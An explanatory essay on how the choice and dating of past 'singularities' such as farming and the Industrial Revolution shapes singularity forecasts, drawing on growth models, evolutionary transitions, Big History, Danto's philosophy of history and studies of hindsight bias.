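# Calling past events singularities: how the choice of turning points affects singularity forecasts

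## What it means to call a past event a singularity

In writing about the future of technology, a singularity is a coming change so sharp that present trends and habits no longer help predict what follows. Most people who expect one think artificial intelligence will cause it, and some predict a date. Some argue that a machine able to improve its own design would soon surpass its makers. Others argue from history that such changes have happened before, usually naming the origin of farming and the Industrial Revolution, and that their number, timing or size gives some indication of when to expect another.

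The historical argument needs a list of earlier breaks. Someone has to choose the events, deciding for example that farming belongs on the list and the stirrup does not, and then date each one. A past "singularity" is an event that someone judges, in retrospect, to have broken with earlier trends so sharply that it opened a new era. A future "singularity" is either a coming break of the same supposed kind or the date at which a fitted curve goes to infinity. A past event becomes a labelled precedent when a forecaster classes it as a singularity or turning point and uses it as data.

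### The senses of the word, and which of them fit the past

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, and the familiar case is a function that grows without limit. For example, 1/x is 10 at x = 0.1, 1,000 at x = 0.001, and undefined at x = 0.

The word "singularity" entered discussions of history through Stanislaw Ulam's memorial essay for his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching a singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, and it includes no date and no test for deciding whether a given change would qualify.

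The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge turned the remark into a thesis about prediction. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described a point at which old models fail, and wrote that novelists trying to extrapolate honestly had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He thought the cause had to be greater-than-human intelligence, whereas von Neumann seemed to him to have been talking about ordinary progress. Vinge (2005) explained his choice of word in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*. In mathematics, he said, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing there has to become infinite, while in physics it is a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know.

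Economists can use "singularity" in a plainer sense. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Robin Hanson defined it as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends" followed by very rapid and uneven change, and he looked for such departures in the world economy's growth rate. By the estimates he used, world output doubled about every 900 years through most of the last seven millennia and now doubles about every 15 years.

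In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) listed nine senses of "singularity" and complained that writers conflate them. He found three main groups, which were accelerating change, a horizon of prediction, and an "intelligence explosion" in which smart systems build smarter ones. Yudkowsky (2007) had already sorted the field into much the same three schools.

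The Industrial Revolution was not a singularity in the mathematical sense, because output, population and the pace of invention stayed finite throughout. A curve fitted to past events may well go to infinity, but only at a date after the last event on the list.

If a singularity is a limit of prediction, a past event can be one only from the viewpoint of people who lived before it. We already know what happened after 1750, for example, so we have to ask whether people living earlier could have foreseen it. That is nearly impossible to answer for the ancestors of the first farmers, who left no writing. The test is also weak because it would count too many events. Someone in Florence in 1400 could hardly have foreseen the world of 1600, yet few forecasters list a singularity between those dates.

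Von Neumann's version has a similar difficulty because it is unclear whose knowledge of human affairs it refers to. Where farming replaced foraging, people stopped living as foragers had, but they still married, quarrelled and buried their dead, so whether human affairs "continued" depends on which affairs one means.

Defining a singularity as a jump in the growth rate works best for past events, because one can estimate doubling times, if roughly, for distant eras. Sandberg identified Hanson's model as the only one in his survey that implies several past singularities. One other definition, used by some writers, also applies to past events and places the singularity at the midpoint of an S-shaped growth curve. When D. J. LePoire fitted such curves to the history of physics, the midpoint fell in 1925. Sandberg concluded that, by that definition, the singularity in physics is already over.

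A forecaster can therefore choose precedents using one sense of "singularity" and predict an event in another sense. Hanson does not seem to do this, since he looks for past jumps in growth and predicts another. Anyone who cites farming and industry in support of Vinge's singularity needs to explain why they are comparable to it. In his 2005 talk, Vinge considered comparisons with the printing press, agriculture, fire, the rise of humankind and the beginning of life, and thought the rise of humankind was perhaps the closest, which makes agriculture a distant comparison at best.

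### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every period. A town of 100 people that doubles every 50 years has 200 people after 50 years, 400 after a century and 102,400 after five centuries. The population keeps growing but is finite at every date. No date on the curve is special. The "knee" where an exponential seems to turn upwards moves when one redraws the graph with a different vertical scale.

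On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. The town's growth becomes a straight line because it rises by the same distance every 50 years. Timelines can also use a logarithmic scale. If the scale measures years before the present, the period from 10 to 100 years ago takes up as much space as the period from one million to ten million years ago.

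Hyperbolic growth is faster, because the percentage rate itself rises as the quantity grows. Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar who works on the mathematics of very long-run history, offers an example in which the quantity is the pace of history, counted in major turning points per year (Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*). In rounded form his formula is

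y = 2 / (2029 − t)

where t is the year. For the year 29 it gives 2/2000, or one turning point per thousand years. For 1829 it gives 2/200, or one per century. From there the pace takes 100 years to double, then 50, then 25, then twelve and a half. Infinitely many doublings fit into the two centuries before 2029, and in 2029 itself the formula divides by zero. Of the three curves only this one has a singularity. With a logarithmic vertical axis it still bends upwards. It becomes straight only if the horizontal axis is logarithmic too and counts the years remaining.

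Logistic growth starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling. Suppose the ratio of households with a telephone to households without one starts at 1 to 16 and doubles every decade. The share of households with a telephone then goes from 6 per cent to 11, 20, 33, 50, 67, 80 and 89. Someone with only the first three figures could easily take them for steady doubling. On a logarithmic scale the curve begins nearly straight and then flattens. Logistic growth has no singularity in the mathematical sense, only an inflexion point, here at 50 per cent, after which growth slows.

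In an equation that Sandberg discusses, a small change in one exponent can determine whether a curve has a singularity. The equation is X′ = gX^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is its growth, g is a constant and φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential and X never becomes infinite. If φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date. If X starts at 1 and initially grows by 2 per cent a year, that date is 50 years away for φ = 2, 100 years for φ = 1.5 and 500 years for φ = 1.1. Historical data are seldom good enough to estimate such an exponent to one decimal place.

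Hardly anyone thinks that a real quantity will become infinite. Sandberg defends models that predict this by arguing that they may describe growth well up to some point and then break down, as the equations of gravity do at their own singularities, and that the breakdown marks a change of regime. This is a fair reply to the objection that infinity is impossible, but it also means that the curve gives a date and very little information about what happens then. Korotayev expects the pace of change to begin a long slowdown around the date his formula yields, whereas Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose chart of milestones supplied the data, expects an enormous acceleration. Korotayev also points out that Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential, although an exponential curve has no singularity.

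A past singularity in Hanson's sense is a change from one exponential growth rate to another. On a logarithmic graph, it appears as a corner where two straight lines meet. By his figures, the line after the Industrial Revolution is about 60 times as steep as the line before it.

### The four steps of a forecast from precedents

Every forecast of this type has to choose a criterion, select the events that meet it, date them and extrapolate. Gerald Hawkins's "mindstep equation", which Sandberg reports, is an example based on only five data points. Hawkins's criterion was a fundamental shift in human thinking, and his equation makes each interval between shifts a quarter as long as the one before. It yields dates near 6100 BCE, 11 CE, 1543 and 1926, followed by 2022 and 2046, and later dates converge on 2053.

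The choice of criterion is a matter of judgement, since the historical record doesn't determine whether to track shifts in thinking, output, population or energy use. Each criterion picks out different events. The printing press is a strong candidate if the criterion is a shift in thinking, but Hanson doesn't include even writing or fire among the innovations that changed the economy's growth rate.

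The choice of events leaves room for judgement even after the criterion is settled. Hanson wrote that the next singularity would be the third or perhaps the fifth, "depending on how you count". Sandberg names two further problems. People know more about recent times and find recent events more dramatic, so they list too many of them. They may also pick events that fit their expectations, perhaps without noticing.

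Turning points are hard to date because they take time. In Hanson's article, the move to farming took a few millennia and the move to industry a few centuries, so anyone compiling a list of turning points has to choose whether to date each one by its first signs, its midpoint or its completion. Vinge allowed that even the coming singularity might have a disputed beginning and end if it arrived slowly. The choice of date affects the forecast. If the mindstep that Hawkins's equation puts in 1926 belonged in 1900 instead, and each interval were still a quarter of the one before, the limit would move from 2053 to 2019.

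A forecaster then has to choose a curve to fit to the events, and different curves give different forecasts. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who collected turning points from a range of sources, found that a logistic curve best fitted their growing complexity, with the present about halfway through the history of the universe. That curve implies a coming slowdown. Kurzweil replotted the same data as a steady exponential and concluded that the rate of major shifts was doubling every decade. Korotayev, using the dates that Modis had published, obtained a hyperbola with a singularity in 2029. Sandberg suspects that people who expect a certain kind of singularity are more likely to try models that contain one.

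### Three meanings of "subjective"

It is natural to call all this subjective, but the complaint can mean quite different things.

Calling this judgment subjective may mean that the result depends on who judges, as when two historians are both asked to name the ten greatest turning points and return different lists. It may also mean that the criterion is vague. "An overwhelming departure from prior trends" clearly includes a sixtyfold rise in a growth rate and excludes a rise of a tenth, but it doesn't settle whether a threefold rise counts. Two judges who agree about everything else may both be unsure about that case, and their agreement doesn't make the criterion more precise. Finally, it may mean that the criterion expresses what the judge values. Just before the famous sentence in his essay, Ulam writes that von Neumann knew the criteria of value in mathematics to be partly aesthetic,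 and feared that civilisation might stop prizing abstract science. If it did, people would presumably include fewer theorems in their lists of milestones.

A definition can have one of these faults without the others. Consider the rule that a singularity has occurred whenever the doubling time of world output falls by a factor of ten or more. The rule is precise, and two people with the same figures will reach the same verdict. But choosing it means treating output as the thing worth measuring, and someone who cared most about the end of slavery or the fall in infant deaths would have written a different rule. Comparing many judges shows how much depends on the individual, and a written threshold removes vagueness, but neither addresses a value that all the judges share.

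A subjective judgement can still be informative, to the extent that it would have been different if the facts had been different. When a patient rates her pain at seven out of ten, the figure depends on her, and there is no sharp boundary between six and seven. But a doctor should not ignore it, because the rating tends to rise when the injury gets worse and fall when it heals.

The label "singularity" can pass that test. Had world output gone on doubling every 900 years after 1750, hardly anyone would now list the Industrial Revolution as a great break. Hanson offers a similar defence, granting that patterns may not continue but arguing that past transitions are among the few concrete guides anyone has. But the label can also depend on irrelevant factors, such as how recently the event took place. Someone compiling a list in 1900 might have given the telegraph the place that the internet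 gets today. A list may therefore be a decent guide to which events were large but a poor guide to their spacing, which forecasters use to predict a date.

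## The criteria by which turning points are chosen

People with different interests use different criteria to decide which past events count as precedents for a singularity. Futurists have asked whether an event defied prediction. Biologists look for new kinds of organism or new ways of passing on information. Historians who cover everything since the Big Bang tend to look for rising complexity, or for the energy that sustains it.

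### Loss of predictability

The computer scientist Nick Szabo objected to Vinge's criterion of unpredictability, arguing that it would make the stock market and most of the weather continuous singularities. Share prices can't be predicted a month ahead, but nobody thinks a new historical era begins every month.

Vinge's defenders reply to Szabo that people can make coarse predictions about the stock market, for example that prices will probably rise over several decades with some crashes on the way. In Vinge's Singularity they could not predict even this much, and could not say whether there would still be human beings. This answers Szabo, but it also disqualifies most of the usual precedents, because someone living in 1700 could have correctly predicted that the people of 1900 would have farms, governments, taxes and wars. Somebody therefore has to decide how much detail to ask for, since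 too many events qualify if only detailed prediction has to fail, as the case of Florence showed, and hardly any qualify if coarse prediction has to fail too.

Vinge chose the rise of humankind as the closest precedent because it brought a much faster way to solve problems. This test is narrower and has little to do with forecasting. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, because each variation has to be tested on real animals. People can try out a "what if" in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines to run such trials even faster. Farming and steam power don't meet this test, since people thought with the same brains before and after. Writing and the computer might, because both let people work through a problem outside their heads.

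### New levels of organisation in biology

Biologists have argued about their criteria more openly than futurists have. In 1995 John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, which treats the history of life as a short series of great changes. *Early evolution without a tree of life* gives their eight transitions:

- replicating molecules enclosed in compartments
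- chromosomes
- DNA and protein, where there had been only RNA
- eukaryotes, the cells with a nucleus that make up animals and plants
- sexual reproduction
- multicellular life
- colonies, such as those of ants
- human societies

Other biologists have chosen very different turning points from the same history. Nick Lane's ten great inventions include sight, warm blood and death, while Eugene Koonin's six transitions include viruses and the animal phyla.

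Maynard Smith and Szathmáry gave two definitions of a major transition, which the philosopher Samir Okasha (2022) compares in *The Major Transitions in Evolution—A Philosophy-of-Science Perspective*. One is a "change in the way that information is stored and transmitted". Under the other, things that could replicate independently before the transition "can replicate only as part of a larger whole after it". The eukaryotic cell meets the replication test, because it probably arose when a bacterium began living inside another microbe and lost the ability to live alone. Human society with language meets only the information test, because people who talk to each other can still have children without their society becoming one organism. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* also gives language as an example of a listed transition that fails the replication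 test.

McShea and Simpson (2011), in *The miscellaneous transitions in evolution*, started from a widespread feeling that life has climbed from bacterium to fish to reptile to human. They proposed looking for a quantity that rises along the way, perhaps intelligence or energy use. If one exists, the transitions have what they called "theoretical unity". They concluded that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list of major transitions lacks it. Herron (2021), in *What are the major transitions?*, quotes their verdict, "Enough is enough", and agrees. He adds that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry admitted their list was somewhat arbitrary.

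Szathmáry has defended the double definition as a "feature not a bug". *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, his revision of the theory, kept both parts of the definition while cutting two entries from the list. His reason, as Okasha reconstructs it, is that new units usually need new ways of handling information. A body made of many cells needs a way to ensure that dividing liver cells produce more liver cells, and an ant colony needs signals. But if information matters because it helps to build new units, that is a poor reason for including cases where no new unit appeared.

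Okasha would keep only the replication test, which removes three of the eight entries (DNA and protein, sex, and human society). Human society was the only entry about human beings, so its removal matters to anyone who wants to extend the list into history. Farming and the steam engine would not qualify under the stricter definition.

Herron accepts losses of this kind and compares them with what happened to Pluto. Astronomers had found more than a thousand other bodies beyond Neptune, and in his view only "blatant gerrymandering" could have kept Pluto a planet while excluding them. So in 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition that Pluto did not meet. Forecasters could likewise write down their rule and then accept every event that meets it, including those that don't fit the curve.

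The purpose of a list also affects what belongs on it. Some scientists look for "hard steps", changes so improbable that life on other planets would seldom get past them. They often start with Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's eight major transitions, but *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* explains why several of these don't qualify. Hard steps should each have happened only once on Earth and should be well spaced in time, but several of the eight transitions clustered very early. Multicellular life arose at least sixteen times, according to an estimate that Okasha cites, so it can hardly be a hard step, although it appears in all eight versions of the major-transitions list that Herron compared.

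### Complexity and energy in Big History

Big History studies the universe, life and humanity as one story. David Christian, the historian who named the field, divides that story by eight thresholds of increasing complexity. Each threshold is a point at which existing components combine into a new arrangement with properties that the components lacked. The eight are the Big Bang, the first stars, the heavier chemical elements, the Earth and solar system, life, human beings who accumulate knowledge from one generation to the next, farming, and the modern revolution of fossil fuels and worldwide exchange. Korotayev and LePoire use a similar criterion in *The Singularity in Big History*. They hold that each jump in evolution combines two existing structures into a new one, with smoother development between jumps.

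Too many things meet Christian's criterion of parts combining into something with new properties. A bicycle does this with wheels, a frame and a chain, but no one proposes it as a threshold. Christian therefore has to judge importance as well to keep the number of thresholds at eight. Theodore Modis made importance itself the criterion.

Robert Aunger, of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, wanted a rule for choosing turning points that depended less on the historian's taste. In *Major transitions in 'big' history* (2007), he gathered more than a hundred candidate events from fourteen sources, ranging from the first stars to the pulley and the three-masted ship. He complained that such lists vary because their compilers seldom have a theory of what belongs. In a companion paper, *A rigorous periodization of 'big' history* (2007), he argued that the compilers of the milestone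 lists behind some singularity forecasts had decided in advance that the events should fall on a line and then picked events to fit it. He thought this explained why the first orang-utan and the transistor appeared on the same list.

He took his own criterion from thermodynamics. When a pan of water simmers, heat enters at the bottom and leaves at the top, and a pattern of circulating currents persists for as long as the stove is on. Physicists call this a non-equilibrium steady state. Aunger treats stars, animals and societies as steady states too, and a major transition is a lasting move to a state with a greater flow of energy. He expects each transition to have three phases:

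1. Something begins to draw on a new source of energy.
2. The extra energy supports a new form of organisation.
3. New controls keep the organisation stable.

In the industrial case, steam came first, the democratic nation state and the corporation provided the organisation, and canals, roads and railways provided the control. His table lists sixteen such transitions, from the first atoms to nuclear power and the World Wide Web.

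Aunger found the same order of phases every time and took this as significant evidence for the theory. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the theory helped to produce it. He counts an energy innovation as significant only if it started a new and lasting form of organisation, so one that didn't would be missing from the table and couldn't count as a counterexample. The theory also influenced some of the dates. Archaeological remains put the first tribes at around 13,000 years ago, but Aunger moved them back to about 400,000 years ago. He placed "Big Man" societies, led by unusually able individuals, between the first tribes and the first states, while granting that such societies are invisible in the archaeological record. He dates the energy source and the new organisation to the same time for both steam and electricity, so those two cases can't show which came first.

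His energy figures raise a different problem, which is how large an increase must be to count as a turning point. He measures the energy flowing through each gram of a structure per second. In his table, this rises by about a fifth between the age of the bow and arrow and the age of farming, and fivefold between the age of watermills and the age of steam. A forecaster who required at least a doubling would keep steam but drop farming, even though farming appears on nearly everyone's list of precedents.

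Aunger used his transitions to forecast that the next one would start around 2010 and last 20 to 25 years. He thought an infinite rate of change implausible because transitions had stopped getting shorter about a century ago. By his figures, the last three lasted 30, 30 and 25 years. But the gaps between transitions were still shrinking, from 250 years before steam to 50, 30 and then 20 years. So even when the events and dates are settled, whether the pace of history seems to be levelling off depends on whether one measures the length of the transitions or the gaps between them.

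### Many events under one name

Most entries on these lists group many events under one name. "The Industrial Revolution" covers thousands of engines, mills, canals, loans and migrations. The philosopher W. H. Walsh called this kind of grouping colligation, in which a historian explains an event by tracing its connections with others and placing them together in a larger whole. Walsh's example was Hitler's reoccupation of the Rhineland in 1936, which makes more sense as one move in a policy of German self-assertion that also included leaving the League of Nations and absorbing Austria. The connections in such a case are real, but the historian decides where the whole begins and ends, and may find good connections well beyond any boundary.

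The sociologist Andrew Abbott defines a turning point by its shape, as a short change between two longer stretches that each keep to a fairly stable course. A process that constantly changes direction has no turning points, and neither does one that bends slowly throughout. The change only has to be short relative to the stretches around it. Farming took a few millennia to establish itself, but people had foraged for hundreds of thousands of years before that and have now farmed for about ten thousand.

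Steven Shapin opened *The Scientific Revolution* (1996) with the sentence "There was no such thing as the Scientific Revolution". He doubted that the changes usually grouped under that name formed a single event, though he did not deny that Galileo, Boyle and Newton did new things, or that some people at the time believed they were changing knowledge on a grand scale. He argued that seventeenth-century Europe had no single enterprise called science that could undergo a revolution. It had various people who studied nature by different methods, often disagreed, and kept a good deal from the Middle Ages. A new manuscript by Newton would not settle the matter, since Shapin and his opponents could agree about every manuscript and still disagree about whether the changes were one event.

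The other dispute is about evidence. Many archaeologists used to believe that modern human behaviour arose suddenly 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, when art, bone tools and finely made blades seem to appear together in Europe. In *The revolution that wasn't* (2000), Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that most of these things appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at different times and places. In their account, people developed the skills gradually in Africa and later carried them elsewhere, so the change looks sudden in Europe because the skills arrived there together. If they are right, the change fails Abbott's test because it has no short middle. That would also weaken the case for Aunger's list, which includes a transition that began 50,000 years ago with the bow and arrow and ended with cave art.

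New finds can remove the human revolution from a forecaster's list of turning points or change its date. For the Scientific Revolution, the forecaster has to defend grouping several developments as one event, because listing Copernicus, the telescope and Newton separately puts three points on the curve instead of one.

### Six inventions and four criteria

In 2011 Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas published the paper *How many singularities are near and how will they disrupt human history?* The number of past singularities depends on the criterion used, as the table shows by testing the same six inventions against four of the criteria. The table applies Vinge's criterion to detailed predictions, and extends Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's information test from biology to human history.

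| Invention | Defeated detailed prediction (Vinge) | New way of storing or transmitting information (Maynard Smith and Szathmáry) | New threshold of complexity (Christian) | New energy source that began a transition (Aunger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Yes: no one was in a position to forecast cooking or life around a hearth | No | No: it came before the human threshold | Yes: cooked food, then bands, then shared customs |
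| Farming | Yes: the first growers could not have foreseen cities or kings | No: people passed on farming by example and speech, as before | Yes | Yes: crops and herds, then chiefdoms, then writing and law |
| Writing | Yes: it began largely as bookkeeping, with no hint of novels | Yes: records could outlast memory | No: it came out of farming societies | No: a control within the farming transition |
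| Printing | Yes: buyers of the first printed Bibles did not expect the Reformation | Yes, though only the copying was new | No | No: a control within the transition to mills |
| Steam power | Yes: early engines pumped water out of mines, and railways came much later | No | Yes, as part of the modern revolution | Yes: steam, then corporations, then railways |
| Computer | Yes: few people in 1945 expected to meet a spouse through one | Yes | No: it falls within the modern revolution | No: a control within the oil and engine transition |
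| **Singularities** | **6** | **3** | **2** | **3** |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Someone who doesn't count faster copying as a new way of transmitting information would remove printing, leaving two entries in that column. Other criteria would give different totals. No invention in the table passes Okasha's replication test, because none turned human beings into parts of a larger organism. Hanson's test, a jump in the economy's growth rate, selects farming and industry.

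The information test and Aunger's test each yield three singularities but have no event in common, so two forecasters could agree on the number while referring to different events. They would also expect different things of the next singularity. Under the information test, a new kind of computer would be expected to bring it about. In Aunger's account, information technology has always arrived late in a transition, to manage changes that a new source of energy had already set off. His human transitions are therefore not direct precedents for a singularity started by intelligent machines.

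### Whether some breaks are real

Farming and industry still stand out as turning points. Each passes Hanson's test and three of the four tests in the table, where no other invention passes more than two. The tests they pass concern different things (prediction, complexity, energy and output), so the result does not depend on one writer's taste. They fail only the test about information, which nobody would expect a plough or a steam engine to pass.

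The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, makes the realist case by starting from features that people expect of the coming Singularity and looking for them in the Industrial Revolution. He finds that technology grew exponentially, in ways that even geniuses failed to extrapolate. Human life underwent vast and disorienting change, including in ecology, ways of thinking and social organisation. The old limits of distance and time gave way. He concludes that the Singularity has already happened, and that it was over by the end of 1918. Shalizi calls this a "semi-crank pet notion", but the method is good because writers set those expectations for a future event, and so did not shape them to fit the nineteenth century.

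Biology also gives realism some support. Herron compared eight versions of the major-transitions list, the oldest from 1974, and all eight include eukaryotic cells, multicellular life and the societies of insects such as ants. Only two include the genetic code. People can evidently agree on the central cases while disagreeing about the definition and the marginal cases.

Big historians probably already knew that the Industrial Revolution was important, and would have rejected any criterion that left it out. But a criterion adjusted to fit known cases can still pick out a good category. Zoologists once treated live birth as a mark of mammals, and dropped it after they found mammals that lay eggs. "Mammal" is still a good category because its members share much else, including warm blood and milk. Farming and industry would likewise need to share something beyond the feature that got them onto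 the list. Aunger suggests that a new form of political organisation grew after each, but with only two cases it is hard to tell a shared feature from a coincidence.

One can also accept that both breaks were real but deny that they were of the same kind. If a valley floods once because of a storm and once because a dam fails, the two dates are a poor guide to the next flood. Philosophers use the term "natural kind" for a class whose members are objectively alike. Okasha thinks that the biological transitions, strictly defined, probably form one, but he doubts that a single theory could explain them all in useful detail, because the first cell and the first ant colony came about through quite different steps. Farming depended on plants and animals that people could domesticate, and industry on coal and engines. A forecaster who counts them as two cases of one thing has to say what the common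 cause was and why it should operate again.

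## Why turning points are recognised only afterwards

Nobody alive in 1760 could have known that the Industrial Revolution was beginning, however much they knew about looms and engines, because the claim that it began around 1760 depends on what happened over the following century. The philosopher Arthur Danto made this argument about history in general in the 1960s. It matters to singularity forecasts because the people who compile lists of precedents already know how each event turned out.

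### Danto's ideal chronicler

Historians routinely describe an event by referring to later ones, in what Danto called "narrative sentences". He imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens, and writes it all down. When Protestant rebels in Prague threw the emperor's officials out of a window in 1618, the chronicler could have described the room, the fall and everyone's intentions. But the chronicler could not have written "the Thirty Years War began today", because nobody could yet know that the fighting would last until 1648. Nor could the chronicler have reported the birth of a great scientist on the day Isaac Newton was born.

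"A singularity began in year X" is also a narrative sentence, because it implies that a new era followed. *What did Danto show?*, a recent paper critical of Danto, accepts this part of his argument. Learning more about the present usually improves our chance of explaining it, but in Danto's cases further research at the time doesn't help, because the answer depends on later events. Anyone who says that a singularity has started is therefore making a prediction about the coming decades, and has to defend it as one.

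Labels that depend on later events can be matters of fact. Danto's further claim that placing an event in a story involves "sheer arbitrariness" goes too far if it rules this out. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that when a population of animals splits in two, nobody can tell whether a new species is starting, because that depends on the animals' distant descendants. Biologists can tell many generations later. Similarly, a historian who chooses which story to tell about 1618 has no choice about how long the fighting lasted. Once someone has settled on a growth test for singularities, later growth determines whether an event passes.

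The argument doesn't rule out forecasting either. The chronicler may record only what is certain, but a gambler in Prague could have offered odds on a long war. According to *Danto's Dialectic*, an assessment of his work, Danto wanted to show that a "substantive philosophy of history", which claims to know the course of history as a whole, is incoherent. A curve of milestones comes close to such a philosophy when its author presents it as the shape of all history up to a final date. Someone who gives another jump in growth a one-in-three chance of arriving this century isn't claiming to know the whole course of history.

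People can also miss a turning point because they lack a concept. In 1831 the young Charles Darwin spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley with the geologist Adam Sedgwick. Neither noticed the scratched rocks and stranded boulders that a glacier had left around them. They didn't have to wait for more evidence, but they lacked the idea of a glacial valley. People in 1760 faced both difficulties, because the consequences of the new machines lay in the future and no government would publish regular figures for national output until the twentieth century.

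### A test on two million diplomatic cables

Danto's argument leaves open how well people can guess which events will matter. Some events, including the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall, looked historic immediately and still do. In *Predicting history*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how often such guesses succeed. They used 1,952,029 cables from the US State Department's archive for 1973 to 1979, most of them about routine business such as officials' travel schedules. These routine cables were essential because the test had to include events that came to nothing as well as events that turned out to matter.

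The researchers scored how important each cable had seemed at the time using 22 markings, such as its level of secrecy or a code word used to request the attention of the president or secretary of state. They weighted the markings after closely reading hundreds of cables. To measure later importance, they checked whether government historians had included the cable, decades later, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary record. The historians had selected 1,723 cables, fewer than one in a thousand.

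The score did contain some information. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution. When the researchers mixed the selected cables with an equal number of others, the score separated the two groups well. Its performance was 0.86 on a scale where 1 means finding every selected cable with no false alarms. With all two million cables included, that figure fell to 0.05, because even a low rate of false alarms produces a great many of them when almost every cable is unimportant.

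Risi and colleagues then gave the task to a learning algorithm as a stand-in for Danto's chronicler. They trained it on cables from 1973 to 1978, using data that included the subject matter of each cable's text and whether the historians had selected it. They tested it on about 322,000 cables from 1979, of which the historians had selected 168.

| Method, tested on the cables of 1979 | Cables picked as historic | Correct picks | Selected cables missed |
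|---|---|---|---|
| Score for importance at the time | 770 | 17 | 151 |
| Learning algorithm | 200 | 27 | 141 |

The algorithm did better mainly by raising fewer false alarms. Of its 173 wrong picks, 83 dealt with the same subjects as its correct ones, so the historians may have chosen a different cable about the same negotiations. But it missed most of what the historians selected. One of the cables it rated lowest was part of a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. The cable was unclassified and looked administrative, but scholars now see it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights.

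Risi and colleagues concluded that Danto was "substantively correct", but rejected the idea that nothing about historical importance is predictable. Their figures also support a more optimistic reading. A cable drawn at random from 1979 had about a one in 1,900 chance of selection, compared with one in 45 for a cable above the cut-off on the score and better than one in eight for one picked by the algorithm. A forecaster would do well to improve on chance by that much.

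The score may also understate what the diplomats knew, because a diplomat marks a cable "secret" to protect a source or a negotiation and may have no opinion about the cable's historical importance. But the historians were looking back only a few decades, at events that mostly took days or months, and the beginning of a change that takes centuries is presumably harder to recognise.

Most of the score's errors were cables that seemed important at the time but turned out not to be. Matthew Connelly, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that there is "a kind of narcissism of the present", and mentioned sports fans who keep saying that a game is one for the history books. If people make the same error about technology, most announcements of a new era will be false alarms, and the rare correct ones will be hard to pick out.

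### How knowing the outcome changes judgement

After the event, people tend to make the opposite mistake of thinking that anyone could have predicted it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it experimentally in a 1975 paper, which a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003).

Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The account left open whether the British won, the Gurkhas won, or the war ended in stalemate, with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the account. Four other groups each read an added final sentence that gave a different outcome as the true one, so three of them read a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

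In one run, students who weren't told the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 34 per cent on average, while students told that the British had won put it at 57 per cent. A false report of a Gurkha victory raised the estimate for that outcome from 21 to 38 per cent. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times with four different events, and in all 24 comparisons, people told that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than people who weren't told. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points.

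The students also differed on which facts had mattered. The account mentioned that British officers became cautious only after serious setbacks. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact as more relevant than students who had heard no ending, and students who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it slightly less relevant. Similarly, a historian who knows that steam power succeeded may find Watt's workshop more significant than anyone did in 1770.

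Raising an estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable. In Fischhoff's example, someone who knows of four wars just like this one, two of them won by the Gurkhas, should think such victories more likely after hearing of another. The mistake is to believe that one would have given the higher estimate before learning the outcome. To test for this, Fischhoff told 80 students the ending and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high. In a third experiment, students who knew the ending tried to guess the answers of students who didn't, and guessed 8.7 points too high.

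Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) used 890 people to repeat the second experiment closely and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call medium. The same study repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40. But the research organisation FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry for *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, also lists two failures, in 2024 and 2025, both of which were extended to look at symptoms of depression. The successful study is good evidence that the bias exists, but the failures suggest that Fischhoff's procedure doesn't produce it reliably in every sample.

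Hindsight bias makes the past events on lists of singularities look more foreseeable than they were, and so less like singularities by Vinge's test of unpredictability. It also encourages people to think they would notice the next one early. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that people to whom the past seems unsurprising may be surprised often in the future.

### What Smith, Malthus and Ricardo saw

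Some of the best economists in history lived through the early decades of the Industrial Revolution and wrote down what they expected, so we can compare their expectations with how the period looks in hindsight.

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engine first went into commercial use. Smith understood that Britain was getting richer, and he explained why with the example of a workshop where ten men, by dividing up the work, made 48,000 pins a day. But he expected growth to stop once a country had acquired its "full complement of riches", after which wages and profits would both be low. He thought Holland was close to this point and China had stopped growing long before. The book mentions steam engines in a story about a boy who tied a string to a valve so that the engine would run by itself while he played.

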